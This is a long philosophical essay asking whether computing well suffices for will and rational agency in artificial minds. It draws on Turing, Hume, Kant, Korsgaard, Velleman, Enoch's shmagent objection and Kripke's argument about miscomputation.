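# Can computation alone account for rational agency and will in artificial minds?

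## What is being claimed when will is identified with computing well?

The computational theory of mind is the view that a mind is a computing system. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), describe it as a family of research programmes and trace it back to the medieval theologian Ramon Llull, who tried to build arguments by turning paper discs with letters on them. Some philosophers and AI researchers extend this view to the will, arguing that to exercise a will is to reason well about what to do, and that to reason well is to compute well. If both premises are true, a machine that computes well enough has a will, whatever it is made of and whoever built it.

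The argument is short, and nearly everything in it depends on what "compute", "will" and "well" mean.

### Computation

When Alan Turing published "On Computable Numbers" in 1936, a computer was a person who did calculations by rote. Thousands of them worked for governments, businesses and research establishments, and Turing set out to describe what such a clerk does. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the central passage.

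The clerk writes symbols in the squares of an arithmetic book. A single row of squares would do as well, so Turing replaced the page with a tape. The number of symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike for anyone to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody sees at once that 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are different numbers. The number of "states of mind" is finite for the same reason as the number of symbols. The clerk's next action depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Turing split the work into steps too simple to divide further. In each step, the clerk changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change state of mind.

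A machine can do this work if it has one internal configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind, and a table that fixes the next step for every combination of configuration and symbols. Turing then removed even the state of mind from his account. He imagined a clerk who does one step, walks away and forgets everything. The work can still continue as long as the clerk leaves a note explaining how to go on. Computation in this sense is the transformation of symbols or states by a fixed, finite procedure. Turing's analysis does not cover why the clerk comes back to the desk, and this omission matters a good deal to the mathematician David Spivak.

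Logicians call the kind of procedure the clerk follows an "effective method". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

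The thesis concerns rote work and does not imply that all reasoning is rote, let alone all deciding. Colombo and Piccinini make the related point that a Turing machine may reproduce a person's inferences even if the person reached them differently.

Computing well is computing correctly and efficiently by some standard. It cannot mean computing everything, because Turing also proved that some well-defined functions are beyond any Turing machine. The clerk's employer sets the standard by asking for the product of two numbers, and a good clerk gets it right in few steps. Emil Post, who published a very similar analysis in the same year, explicitly assumed that "an outside agency" gives the worker the problem in symbolic form. When no employer names the function, it is hard to say what determines which one a machine computes.

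### Will, desire and intention

A party guest who works out from a timetable that the last train leaves at 23:10 is doing theoretical reasoning, which concerns what to believe. If the guest then considers whether to catch that train or stay and pay for a taxi, the reasoning is practical, because it concerns what to do. Both can use the same facts, but a guest who has read the timetable correctly may still not have decided anything. Immanuel Kant held that reason can move someone to act without the help of a desire, which David Hume denied.

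A desire is a state that disposes its owner to bring something about. Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by their direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world changes to match them. If a party guest believes that the train leaves at 23:10 and the departure board shows 22:50, the belief is wrong and should change. If the guest wants to be home by midnight and is still dancing at one, the desire is unsatisfied rather than false.

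A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system desires it. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at twenty degrees, but few people would say it wants to.

An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides later planning and resists reconsideration. A guest at a party can want both to stay and to leave. But once the guest intends to leave, they find their coat, refuse another drink, and don't reconsider whenever a good song comes on.

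A will is the capacity to decide what to do, act on that decision and hold to it. It overlaps with rational agency, which is acting for reasons, with means fitted to ends and consistent attitudes. But someone who decides on a foolish plan and sticks to it has exercised a will without much rationality. Some philosophers require more of a will. In *Philosophy of AI*, a survey of the field, Müller reads Harry Frankfurt as reserving the word for the power to overrule one's preferences by rational thought, as when a person who likes meatballs would prefer not to like them. On that definition, reasoning is already part of the will, so less argument is needed to identify will with computing.

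### Three claims and a chess program

People who connect will with computation may be making any of three claims. The realisation claim is that the right kind of computation can implement a will. The sufficiency claim is that any system that computes well enough thereby has a will. The identity claim is that exercising a will is the same thing as computing well.

The identity claim is the strongest. If it is true, anything that computes well has a will, so the sufficiency claim is also true. The realisation claim then follows too, provided some machine can compute well enough. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. The realisation claim is about the kind of computation, meaning how a system is organised, and a slow, error-prone program might be of the right kind. The sufficiency and identity claims are about how well a system computes.

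A chess program shows how someone can accept the realisation claim and reject the other two. Suppose the program is comparing two moves. If it captures a knight, the opponent has two replies, leading to positions that the program scores at +3 and −5. If it makes a quiet king move, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so it values the capture at −5 and the king move at 0, and plays the king move. Real programs examine far more positions, but the principle can be the same. The scores function as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them.

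Nothing in this example counts against the realisation claim. The program compares options, selects one and plays it, and those are at least parts of what a will does. The fact that the program is a mechanism does not count against the claim either. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that human beings consist of cells, each a mindless mechanism, and if that does not rule out free will in people, then the mechanical make-up of an AI system does not rule it out either. A richer program that carried standing aims and plans from one move to the next might have everything a will requires.

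The program as described has much less, however well it plays. It settles on a move only in the sense that the search stops. On its next turn it searches again, and it drops the plan behind the king move if that plan now scores even a point lower than another, because it has no commitment to the plan. Nothing in the search bears on whether to play chess at all. Faster hardware would make the program a stronger player without supplying any of this. If a programmer reverses the sign of every final score, the same search will choose moves that lead towards defeat, just as quickly and with no more errors. A critic of the sufficiency claim can argue that the goal has reversed while the quality of the computing has stayed the same, so the goal cannot come from that quality.

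A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that chess is too narrow. Computing well enough might mean computing well across every sort of problem, including the problem of which problems to take up, and a system with that breadth might need lasting goals and commitments to get anything done. On this reading the chess program is no longer a counterexample, but the defender still has to show how goals would arise from the breadth rather than being built in along with it.

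The case against the identity claim is easier to see in a human opponent who works out that the king move is best but takes the knight anyway, out of impatience. She has settled what to do and done it. If exercising a will were just computing well, she would not have exercised hers, which is an odd thing to say of someone who has just made a deliberate blunder. The defender can reply that when she moved, she must have rated the capture higher, all things considered, and so computed correctly by her preferences at that moment. That reply is consistent, but if every choice is taken as proof of a matching preference, no choice could count as evidence against the claim.

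Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, come close to identifying will with computing well, and they also use chess as an example. In their "Conscious Turing Machine", many processors compete at each tick of a clock to place a small chunk of information in a short-term memory, which then broadcasts it to all the others. Given a chess position, different processors propose moves, the machine broadcasts questions such as what would follow each move, and it converges on the move it rates highest. Blum and Blum define the exercise of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one believed to have the greatest utility. On their account, any animal or machine with a brain of this design can exercise free will.

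Their position is more modest than the definition suggests. They deny that anything has free will itself, which they define as the ability to violate physics. Their machine looks for the action that best suits its goals, so the goals are in place before the computing begins. At most, then, they claim that choosing is computing well. The claim does not cover having goals or keeping to a choice once it is made.

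### Hobbes and Spinoza

Thomas Hobbes accepted one premise of the argument and rejected the other. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He held that logicians add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and that writers on politics add up agreements to find people's duties. This is very nearly the premise that to reason well is to compute well.

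Hobbes distinguished willing from reasoning. In the chapter *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he described appetite as a small motion within the body towards something, and aversion as a motion away from it. He defined deliberation as the alternation of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing, until the person either does it or thinks it impossible. The will is the last appetite in the series, immediately before the act. Medieval philosophers had defined the will as "rational appetite", but Hobbes argued that if they were right, nobody could act voluntarily against reason, and people do. He added that beasts also deliberate and therefore have wills.

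Hobbes thought that whoever sees furthest down the chain of consequences deliberates best. But on his view foresight only raises appetites and aversions, and the will is one of these, which conflicts with the identity claim. Because he takes appetites to be motions in a body, his view fits the realisation claim, or at least the idea that a will is a mechanical process. His account is limited, though, because it treats the will as a single act and leaves no room for a decision made on Monday that holds until Friday. He counts an earlier resolve that comes to nothing as merely an inclination.

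Baruch Spinoza seems to take the opposite side. In *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that "the will and the intellect are one and the same," which looks like an unqualified identity claim. His proof starts from a single act of will, the mind's affirming that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. This affirmation requires the idea of a triangle, and Spinoza argued that the idea of a triangle must also involve the affirmation, so the affirmation is nothing more than the idea. Because he had picked the example at random, he took the same to hold for every act of will, with "will" and "intellect" being only general names for these particular acts and ideas. He was arguing against René Descartes, who had explained error by supposing that the will reaches further than the intellect and assents to what the intellect has not grasped.

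Just before this proof, however, Spinoza warned that by "will" he meant the faculty of affirming and denying, not the desire by which the mind wants a thing or avoids it. His conclusion is about assent, which belongs to theoretical reasoning. It could be correct and still leave open whether deciding to catch a train is a kind of understanding. The distinction is provisional, according to the editorial notes to the English translation, since Spinoza draws the line between will and desire differently in Part 3. Still, the proof supports the identity claim only with an added premise, that judging an action to be best and settling on it are a single act. The example of the impatient chess player is a reason to doubt this premise.

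Spinoza also granted that a man who perceives nothing but his hunger and thirst, and stands at equal distances from food and drink, would starve. A chess program that chose by score alone would get stuck in the same way between two moves of equal score, so its programmer adds a rule, such as taking whichever move is first on the list.

### Agents, responsibility and interests

Which claim is true affects how people should treat very capable machines. If the sufficiency claim holds, capability is evidence of a will, and more capable systems are better candidates for being agents. If only the realisation claim holds, a machine could outperform every human at every task and have no will, while a much weaker machine could have one because of how it is organised, so test scores would not show which machines have a will.

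Responsibility is the most familiar case. Courts hold a person responsible for a premeditated crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking, and List takes this as a guide to what free will requires: an agent must act on beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires must control what it does. List would ask whether treating an AI system as having these things explains its behaviour well, and concludes that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people tend to assume. Müller is more hesitant. Engineers ordinarily build an optimising machine and supply its objectives, and Müller considers it an open question whether a nonliving system can have "real goals", which have value for the system itself and which it recognises as important after reflection. Without such reflection, in his view, AI systems would not be moral agents. Either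 someone else or nobody would then be to blame for the harm they cause.

A being has interests if things can go better or worse for it. One common view holds that this requires desires that events can satisfy or frustrate, and therefore that switching off a machine without desires does it no wrong, however clever it is. But if desires came with computing well, companies that set out only to build better problem-solvers would also be producing beings with an interest in how people treat them.

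## Can reasoning alone move an agent to act?

If computing well were enough to give an agent desires, reasoning would have to be able to create a motive where none existed. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that it cannot. In much of the later debate, philosophers either repair his argument or try to avoid its conclusion.

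### Hume's argument

Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate any action of the will, and that it can never oppose a passion, by which he meant any desire or emotion. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he defined the will as only the impression people feel when they knowingly begin a new movement.

Hume's argument starts from two kinds of reasoning. Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, while probable reasoning works out from experience what causes what. Hume thought hardly anyone would claim that demonstration moves people by itself. In his example, a merchant uses computation to total an account with someone and learn what single sum will settle the debt. A merchant with nothing to pay or buy could add the same figures just as correctly and have no use for the answer.

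Arithmetic therefore affects action only through beliefs about causes and effects, so Hume turned to those. Suppose someone with toothache learns that clove oil dulls pain, and now wants clove oil. Someone without toothache can learn the same fact and not want any. The first person already had an aversion to the pain, and learning about clove oil only gave it a new direction. Hume held that causal reasoning never does more than redirect existing motives, because the connection between a cause and an effect cannot interest us if we are indifferent to both.

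Hume concluded that reason cannot hold back a passion, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse and reason cannot supply one. This is the context of his remark that reason is "the slave of the passions". He explained the apparent struggle between reason and passion as a struggle between two kinds of passion. Some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are usually so calm that people mistake them for reason. He described strength of mind as calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

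Hume had a separate argument that passions cannot conflict with reason. Beliefs can be true or false because they are copies of how things are, but passions copy nothing. Hume wrote that his anger no more referred to other things than his being over five feet tall did. Reasoning can correct the beliefs that go with a passion, so someone who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it on learning that it is bitter. But once the beliefs are true and the means effective, there is nothing left to correct. Hume therefore accepted that even a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger makes no mistake in reasoning.

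If Hume is right, the identity claim is false. A machine that only traced relations between ideas and between events could foresee the results of every action open to it and still not act. The realisation claim could still be true, because Hume gives no reason to think that a passion could not be a mechanism.

The comparison with height is the weakest part of the case, because anger and desire, unlike height, have objects. People are angry at someone and about something, and a desire for fruit is directed at fruit. Michael Smith's modern version of the argument, first published in 1987, drops the comparison and relies on direction of fit. Smith argued that having a motivating reason partly consists in having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and being in such a state means desiring something. He concluded that every motivating reason includes a desire,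 so belief alone cannot be one.

Smith explained the metaphor of fit by how beliefs and desires tend to behave. A belief tends to lapse when the agent perceives that it is false, whereas a desire persists and disposes the agent to change things. By this test, a thermostat's setting looks rather like a desire, since a reading below the setting turns on the heating and leaves the setting unchanged. A Humean can accept that, or can add another condition on desire that thermostats don't meet.

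A single mental state might both represent the world and motivate action. For example, believing that racism is wrong might itself involve being motivated to act. Smith replied that such a state is incoherent because it would have to fit the world and also have the world fit it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that this confuses two contents. The belief is that racism is wrong, while the motivation is to reduce racism, so one state could fit the world in the first respect and motivate us to change it in the second. Smith can then argue only that such states explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires don't. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it falls well short of a proof. David Lewis attacked a related idea with a theorem about how beliefs and desires change with new evidence.

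### Desires that come from deliberation

Even if Smith is right, he has shown only that a desire is present whenever someone acts, not where that desire came from. Thomas Nagel had already used this gap in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in a passage that Pigden quotes in full and then tries to refute in *A Niggle at Nagel*.

Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply arise, from motivated desires, which people reach by deliberating. Philippa Foot, who adopted his argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. The man does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but Nagel would say that this is true only because the thought of that hunger moves him to shop. Anyone who acts for the sake of an outcome counts as wanting it, so the desire is logically necessary for the action but need not be one of its causes.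 The man's belief about tomorrow could have caused him to act by itself.

Pigden thinks that Nagel's argument has misled several distinguished philosophers, including John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, into denying that causally active desires play any part in action. As Pigden reconstructs it, Nagel argues that because "I do this because I believe it will bring about that" entails "I want that", the want is not a separate cause of the action. Pigden replies that our ordinary notion of wanting is a causal one. If so, the first statement may entail the second because it reports, in part, that a real desire helped cause the action. Similarly, having sunburn entails having been exposed to the sun, even though the sun caused the burn.

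Pigden's objection seems right as far as it goes. Nagel showed that an agent's desire might merely follow from his being moved to act, so we can't infer that a desire moved him from the fact that he must have wanted to act. But Nagel did not show that belief alone ever moves anyone to act.

Sinhababu defends a form of the Humean theory on which every action requires a desire, and reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. A person who reasoned from beliefs alone to a wholly new desire would be a counterexample. A Humean will answer that Foot's shopper, an apparent counterexample, already had a standing wish not to suffer, so calm and common that nobody thinks to mention it. Almost everyone has such a wish, so it is hard to see what observation would settle the matter.

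Nagel's concern extended to morality. If beliefs move people only with the help of desires, then another person's pain gives me a reason to help only if I happen to care, and I can be callous without making any error. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars who likes to eat human brains. A Humean thinks the mantis could fully understand that eating people is wrong and still eat them. Nagel's allies have to say either that this understanding would stop her or that she is not fully rational.

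### Kant and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant thought the mantis's reason could stop her. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he wrote that "the will is nothing but practical reason", which on its face is a direct statement of the identity claim. He argued that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *conception* of a law. A stone falls as the law of gravity requires without having any idea of it, while a person who keeps a promise because promises ought to be kept is acting on a principle. Getting from a principle to an action takes reasoning, so the capacity to do it, which Kant called a will, is reason put to practical use.

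In a being whose reason always determined what it did, willing and reasoning well would coincide. Kant called this a holy will and said that "ought" does not apply to it. Human wills are also subject to impulses, so for humans the principles of reason are commands, which they can disobey. A person who disobeys still has a will, so Kant identifies the will with a *capacity* to reason about action, which in humans often works badly. The identity claim, which is about computing *well*, goes further than Kant did, even if all reasoning is computing.

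Some of Kant's commands are easy to square with Hume because they only tell people how to achieve ends they already have. Whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, so far as reason decides their conduct. Kant noted that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as means to their ends. But Hume could not accept the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws, whatever their ends may be. Kant admitted that no example could prove that anyone has ever acted on it alone, without desire, since someone who refuses to make a lying promise may secretly be afraid of disgrace.

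Kant's formula also gives practical reason a larger role than many philosophers now do. Joseph Raz treats practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning about a special subject, namely reasons for action. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix argues that this cuts thought off from action. A tree is the way it is whatever I think, and my thought about it is correct if it matches the tree. My thought of cooking dinner with my partner is different, because having that thought is part of what makes my activity count as cooking dinner with him. If a verdict about what I ought to do is like the thought about the tree, a separate will has to take over before I act, and in Fix's view I would not really be acting *from* the verdict. On Raz's view, a program that printed the right answer to every question about what ought to be done would have finished its practical reasoning without acting on any of its answers.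 Anyone who wants to identify the will with reasoning therefore needs a kind of thought that produces what it represents.

Christine Korsgaard, the leading modern defender of Kant's view, answered Hume by distinguishing two kinds of scepticism. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason by itself gives any substantial guidance about what to do, while motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason can move anyone to act. She argued that motivational scepticism, including Hume's, has no force of its own and always rests on content scepticism. Russell sets out her reply and disputes it in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*.

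Suppose a woman sees that an hour at the dentist would spare her months of pain, but she is unmoved and stays at home. If reason requires prudence, she is being irrational, and her indifference is no more evidence against that requirement than a mistake in addition is evidence against arithmetic. Hume would deny that she is irrational, because he held that preferring one's own lesser good to the greater is not contrary to reason. But he needs this view about what reason requires before he can treat her indifference as a sign that reason is powerless to motivate action.

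Korsgaard is right that Hume cannot make his case simply by pointing to people who are unmoved. But her reply leaves open whether there are requirements of the kind she needs, and why a being that recognised one would be moved by it. One could answer the second question by definition, counting as rational only those who are moved. Pigden objects that Foot does this in her later work, and compares it to theft rather than honest toil. The mantis could agree that she is not "rational" in this sense and still not be moved to stop eating.

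### Carroll's tortoise

Hume and Kant both wrote as though it were clear enough what happens when someone draws a conclusion. Lewis Carroll, a logician as well as a children's author, raised a difficulty about even that step in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two statements taken from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
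- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal, and it challenges Achilles to force it to by logic. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as a new premise, C, and grants it. But someone could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, it says, unless they also granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as D, and the same objection then requires E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

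C is true, but it is only another premise, and the reasoner still has to draw the conclusion. There is the same gap between thinking and acting. A woman means to post a letter today and knows that the post office shuts in ten minutes. She can add the belief that anyone in her position ought to leave now and still stay in her chair.

A Humean will say that the agent needs a strong enough desire. This helps only if the desire is a force that acts on her, because "I want to post this letter", taken as a premise, just adds one more premise to her reasoning. A Kantian can say that reason itself moves her to act. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard notes that philosophers have often identified reason with the active power of the mind, in contrast to perception and passion, and mentions Aristotle and Kant. Carroll's regress is a problem for anyone who thinks of reason as a set of truths, but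 if reason is an activity, the regress is no evidence that it cannot move people.

A computer does not get stuck as Achilles does. A program that stores A and B as data, and has a rule for deriving consequences in its code, will print Z. If a programmer moved the rule from the code into the data, the problem would return, because the rule would be one more line in memory until other code applied it. In a Turing machine, the table of instructions serves as the code, and the machine carries out each entry without first consulting a further rule that permits it. A designer can just as easily connect the result to a motor, so that deriving "the post office shuts in ten minutes" starts a delivery robot moving towards the door.

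So the machine escapes the regress. People do too, since they draw conclusions all day and cannot be consulting an endless series of rules each time. It is therefore no objection to a machine that at some point it just applies a rule. But escaping the regress is little evidence that the machine reasons. A falling stone also goes from one state to the next without consulting a rule, and a faulty program that derived from A and B that the sides were *un*equal would escape the regress as smoothly as a correct one.

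Acting for a reason seems to take more than a disposition to move between states, because the agent has to take the step because the considerations support it and be open to correction when they do not. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, describes full agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to one's appreciation of reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. A program could have routines that check its own inferences and repair bad rules. The last of those routines would run unchecked, but so does the last check that any person makes. Rules supplied by a designer are therefore not enough for acting on reasons, but the unchecked final routine is no ground for saying that a machine could never do it.

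A Humean would call the link between the delivery robot's sentence and its motor a desire, or at least the robot's substitute for one. The Humean would add that the designer could have reversed the link, like the scores in the chess program, without making any inference less accurate. Someone who considers the link part of reason has to show that certain other links would be errors in reasoning, regardless of the robot's purpose.

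### Norms from the nature of agency

Constitutivism attempts to show this. Schafer (2019), in *Kant: Constitutivism as Capacities-First Philosophy*, defines it as the view that the nature of a thing explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. The usual illustration is chess. Playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent, so a player who ignores a mate in one has made a mistake by a standard that comes with the game. If agency also has a built-in aim, then being an agent is enough to subject someone to a standard, without a desire to ground it.

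In Korsgaard's version, agents make themselves into agents whenever they act. Ally (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Action, Reason and Will*. When people deliberate, they must take themselves to be free, so they cannot regard their strongest inclination as settling the matter. They therefore need a principle of choice that does not come from inclination. Korsgaard holds that this principle is the categorical imperative, and that choosing by it makes a person a unified agent rather than a series of impulses.

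Ally argues that the moral law cannot be derived from the premise of freedom in deliberation. A person could rise above her present inclinations by following the rule of a monastic order, or by doing whatever her grandmother would have done. Either principle would give her life a good deal of unity. Korsgaard needs to explain why these principles are not enough, and the idea of freedom alone does not seem to explain it.

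Kant tests a principle by considering whether it could hold as a universal law. For example, a man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan that he knows he cannot repay. If everyone in need made such promises, no one would believe them, so the principle defeats itself. A program could run this kind of check on any principle it received, but running the check is not the same as governing oneself by the result, which is what Korsgaard's theory is about.

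J. David Velleman proposed that action has a more modest aim, which is to make sense to the agent. People who forget why they walked into the kitchen tend to stop in the doorway, as if they could not go on with something they no longer understood. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, explains the mechanism Velleman had in mind. If someone offers you a cookie and you form the intention to take it, you also form the belief that you will take it. You have a standing desire to know what you are doing, which you can now satisfy only by taking the cookie. This extra motive is normally enough to get you to take it, which makes the belief true.

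Of the theories of the will considered so far, this one comes closest to the identity claim. On this theory, deciding is a kind of forecasting, which computers plainly do. Forecasts are also judged by their accuracy, which doesn't depend on what the forecaster would like.

Yet the theory also needs two things that are not forecasts, prior motives and a desire for self-knowledge. Ferrero notes that, for Velleman, an intention reinforces motives that were already sufficient to move the agent. If someone has no appetite for cookies and no other motive for taking one, the belief that they will take one has no motive to reinforce. Without the desire for self-knowledge, a system whose behaviour was about to diverge from its forecast could just as well revise the forecast and be no less accurate. Hume would have recognised this desire as a calm passion. In some of his work, Velleman attributed the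 aim of self-knowledge to a part of the mind rather than to the person. This makes it more like a thermostat's goal and perhaps easier to give to a machine, but someone would still have to put it there.

Ally makes a different objection, that Velleman's account leaves people without any real self-determination. For Velleman, acting autonomously means acting in accordance with one's awareness of one's strongest motives. A person who did only that might seem to be a well-informed spectator of her own behaviour.

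### The shmagent

In a 2006 paper, David Enoch granted Korsgaard and Velleman their accounts of what agency is, but argued that these would not help them. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but lacking whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. If we tell a shmagent that it cannot count as acting unless it aims to constitute itself, or to make sense to itself, it can reply that it does not care about acting and is happy to "shmact" instead.

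Enoch compared agency to a game. The rules of chess determine which move is correct, but they don't settle what a player should do if the building is about to collapse. The rules matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Likewise, Enoch argued, the norms of agency matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that reason would have to come from outside those norms.

Korsgaard answers that nobody can opt out of agency, because human beings are condemned to choose and act. Ferrero develops this in two ways. First, every other activity falls within agency, so playing chess and giving it up are both actions. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to consider whether to continue, but a person who considers whether to remain an agent is weighing reasons for action, which is what agents do. If the shmagent genuinely takes part in the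 argument, demanding reasons and assessing the answers, it is an agent.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends constitutivism, but thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable. Agency is easy to escape, by falling asleep or being hit by a bus. A person can leave it on purpose only by acting, but Silverstein argues that this doesn't make it inescapable, since he can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, and he isn't trapped there.

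His own reply begins from an ambiguity that Velleman had pointed out. The question may come from an agent considering whether to stop being one, as people do when they consider a nap, a general anaesthetic or throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. This is a sensible question, but because an agent is asking it, the answer depends on whatever norm governs agents. That norm keeps its authority even when it favours ceasing to be an agent. Or the question may concern a being that is not an agent. Such a being cannot act for reasons, so no reasons apply to it. A sleeping person, for example, does not wake up for a reason. Silverstein remarks that he could declare that rocks perform "ractions", but that this would not show that there are reasons for raction.

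This all depends on the principle that only a being that can act on reasons can have them. Enoch at times appears to reject this principle, and he holds that the question "Why be an agent rather than a shmagent?" is at least intelligible on its face, which would count in his favour. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if no one had a reason to be an agent. Schafer adds that the objection threatens only constitutivists who hope to silence every sceptic, and that Kant never tried to do this. Even if constitutivists can answer Enoch, they still face Kieran Setiya's objection that the aim of action is too thin to yield norms with much content.

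If the replies to Enoch work, they show that agents are bound by the norms of agency. The sufficiency claim requires that whatever computes well enough *is* an agent, which is a different claim. Imagine a program that proves theorems in geometry, always infers Z from A and B, and has no tendency to unify itself or to make sense of what it does. By Silverstein's principle, it has no reasons for action and so ignores none, and its lack of an agent's aim is not a flaw in its geometry. Ferrero's reply would apply to the program only if it joined the argument. If it printed the shmagent's speech, it would refute itself provided that printing those words amounted to demanding a reason, and the quality of its proofs would not settle whether it did.

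## What makes a computation a good one?

We judge whether a machine computes well by comparing what it does with what it ought to do. Turing's clerk has an employer who makes that comparison. If computing well is also what gives a machine a will of its own, it matters who or what makes the comparison for the machine.

### Addition and overflow

An adding machine that stores each number in eight binary digits can hold any whole number from 0 to 255. It adds 100 and 100 and gives 200. But 200 plus 100 is 300, which needs a ninth digit. The machine has no room for it, and the eight digits it keeps stand for 44. Most people would say the machine has overflowed and got the sum wrong.

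Another function fits everything the machine did. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, which nobody considers a mistake. Arithmetic on a clock with 256 hours gives 50, 200 and 44 for the same three problems, and programmers sometimes want exactly that. So the machine is either adding incorrectly or doing clock arithmetic correctly. More tests won't settle which, because both descriptions predict the same output for every pair of numbers it can take. An engineer who opens the case may find that the wire carrying the last digit isn't connected to anything. She could then explain the 44, but she still wouldn't know whether the wire should have been connected.

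The philosopher Saul Kripke first raised this problem about people, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and says 125. Kripke invented a function called "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both functions, so Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition. Sider's teaching handout *HO Kripkenstein* lists the obvious answers: the person intended to add, meant what their community means, has always carried digits in columns, or is disposed to say 125. Kripke found none of these sufficient. For instance, people have no disposition to give the sum of numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and some of their dispositions are to make mistakes.

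In lectures in 1984, Kripke applied the argument to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript. Kripke argued against the view that multiplying in one's head consists in running a multiplication program on the brain. This view has to explain what makes a program a *multiplication* program. The explanation cannot be that the brain running it would give the right product for any two numbers, because brains have limited storage. (A machine with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them a column at a time, since it has to remember only the carry, but no such machine can multiply all numbers.) A Turing machine has unlimited tape and can multiply any two numbers, but it is an abstraction, and every physical copy of it will sooner or later break down. In a passage that Gandon quotes, Wittgenstein remarked that we talk as if a machine's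 parts could move in only one way, forgetting that they might bend, break off or melt.

Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that matches multiplication for numbers below some N and otherwise gives zero, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever produce an answer that distinguishes the two functions.

According to Burgess, Kripke's central point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has not dealt with what things are supposed to do for four centuries. This is a problem for the reply that a multiplying machine *would* give the product if it didn't malfunction. An engineer can say that a machine is malfunctioning considered as a multiplier, or considered as a nultiplier, and each of those may be a physical matter, but someone still has to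 say which of the two the machine is. Feser (2012) makes the same point about addition in *Kripke contra computationalism*: whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, so we can't use malfunctions to find out which program that is.

One response appeals to David Lewis's idea that some distinctions exist in nature itself, like the planes along which a crystal splits. Multiplication might be a more natural function than nultiplication, and a machine might compute the most natural function that roughly fits its behaviour. Burgess says he can respond to this only with an incredulous stare. Even if the response works against nultiplication, it does little to settle which function the overflowing adder computes, because clock arithmetic is as mathematically respectable as addition.

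In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Edward Stabler argued that the standard account of computing a function can escape Kripke's objection without circularity. One could, for example, specify the temperatures and voltages at which a machine has to work, without using the word "malfunction". This would deal with melted parts, but the adder produces its 44 at room temperature with every component intact, so calling that an error requires a further fact about what the machine is for.

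### Miscomputation

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, defines miscomputing as computing in a way that violates a norm for what the system should compute. Suppose three devices of the same make should all respond to a certain input with no more than five volts. The first does so, the second puts out nine volts, and the third is so badly broken that it puts out nothing. Tucker says the second device miscomputes, while the third does not compute at all.

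To say that a device miscomputes, Tucker needs separate accounts of what it actually computes and what it should compute. He bases the first on the device's internal organisation, and the second at least partly on something outside the device, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or a role in a larger system. He treats brains the same way, so part of a brain miscomputes if a lesion causes it to compute one function when the organism needs another to survive.

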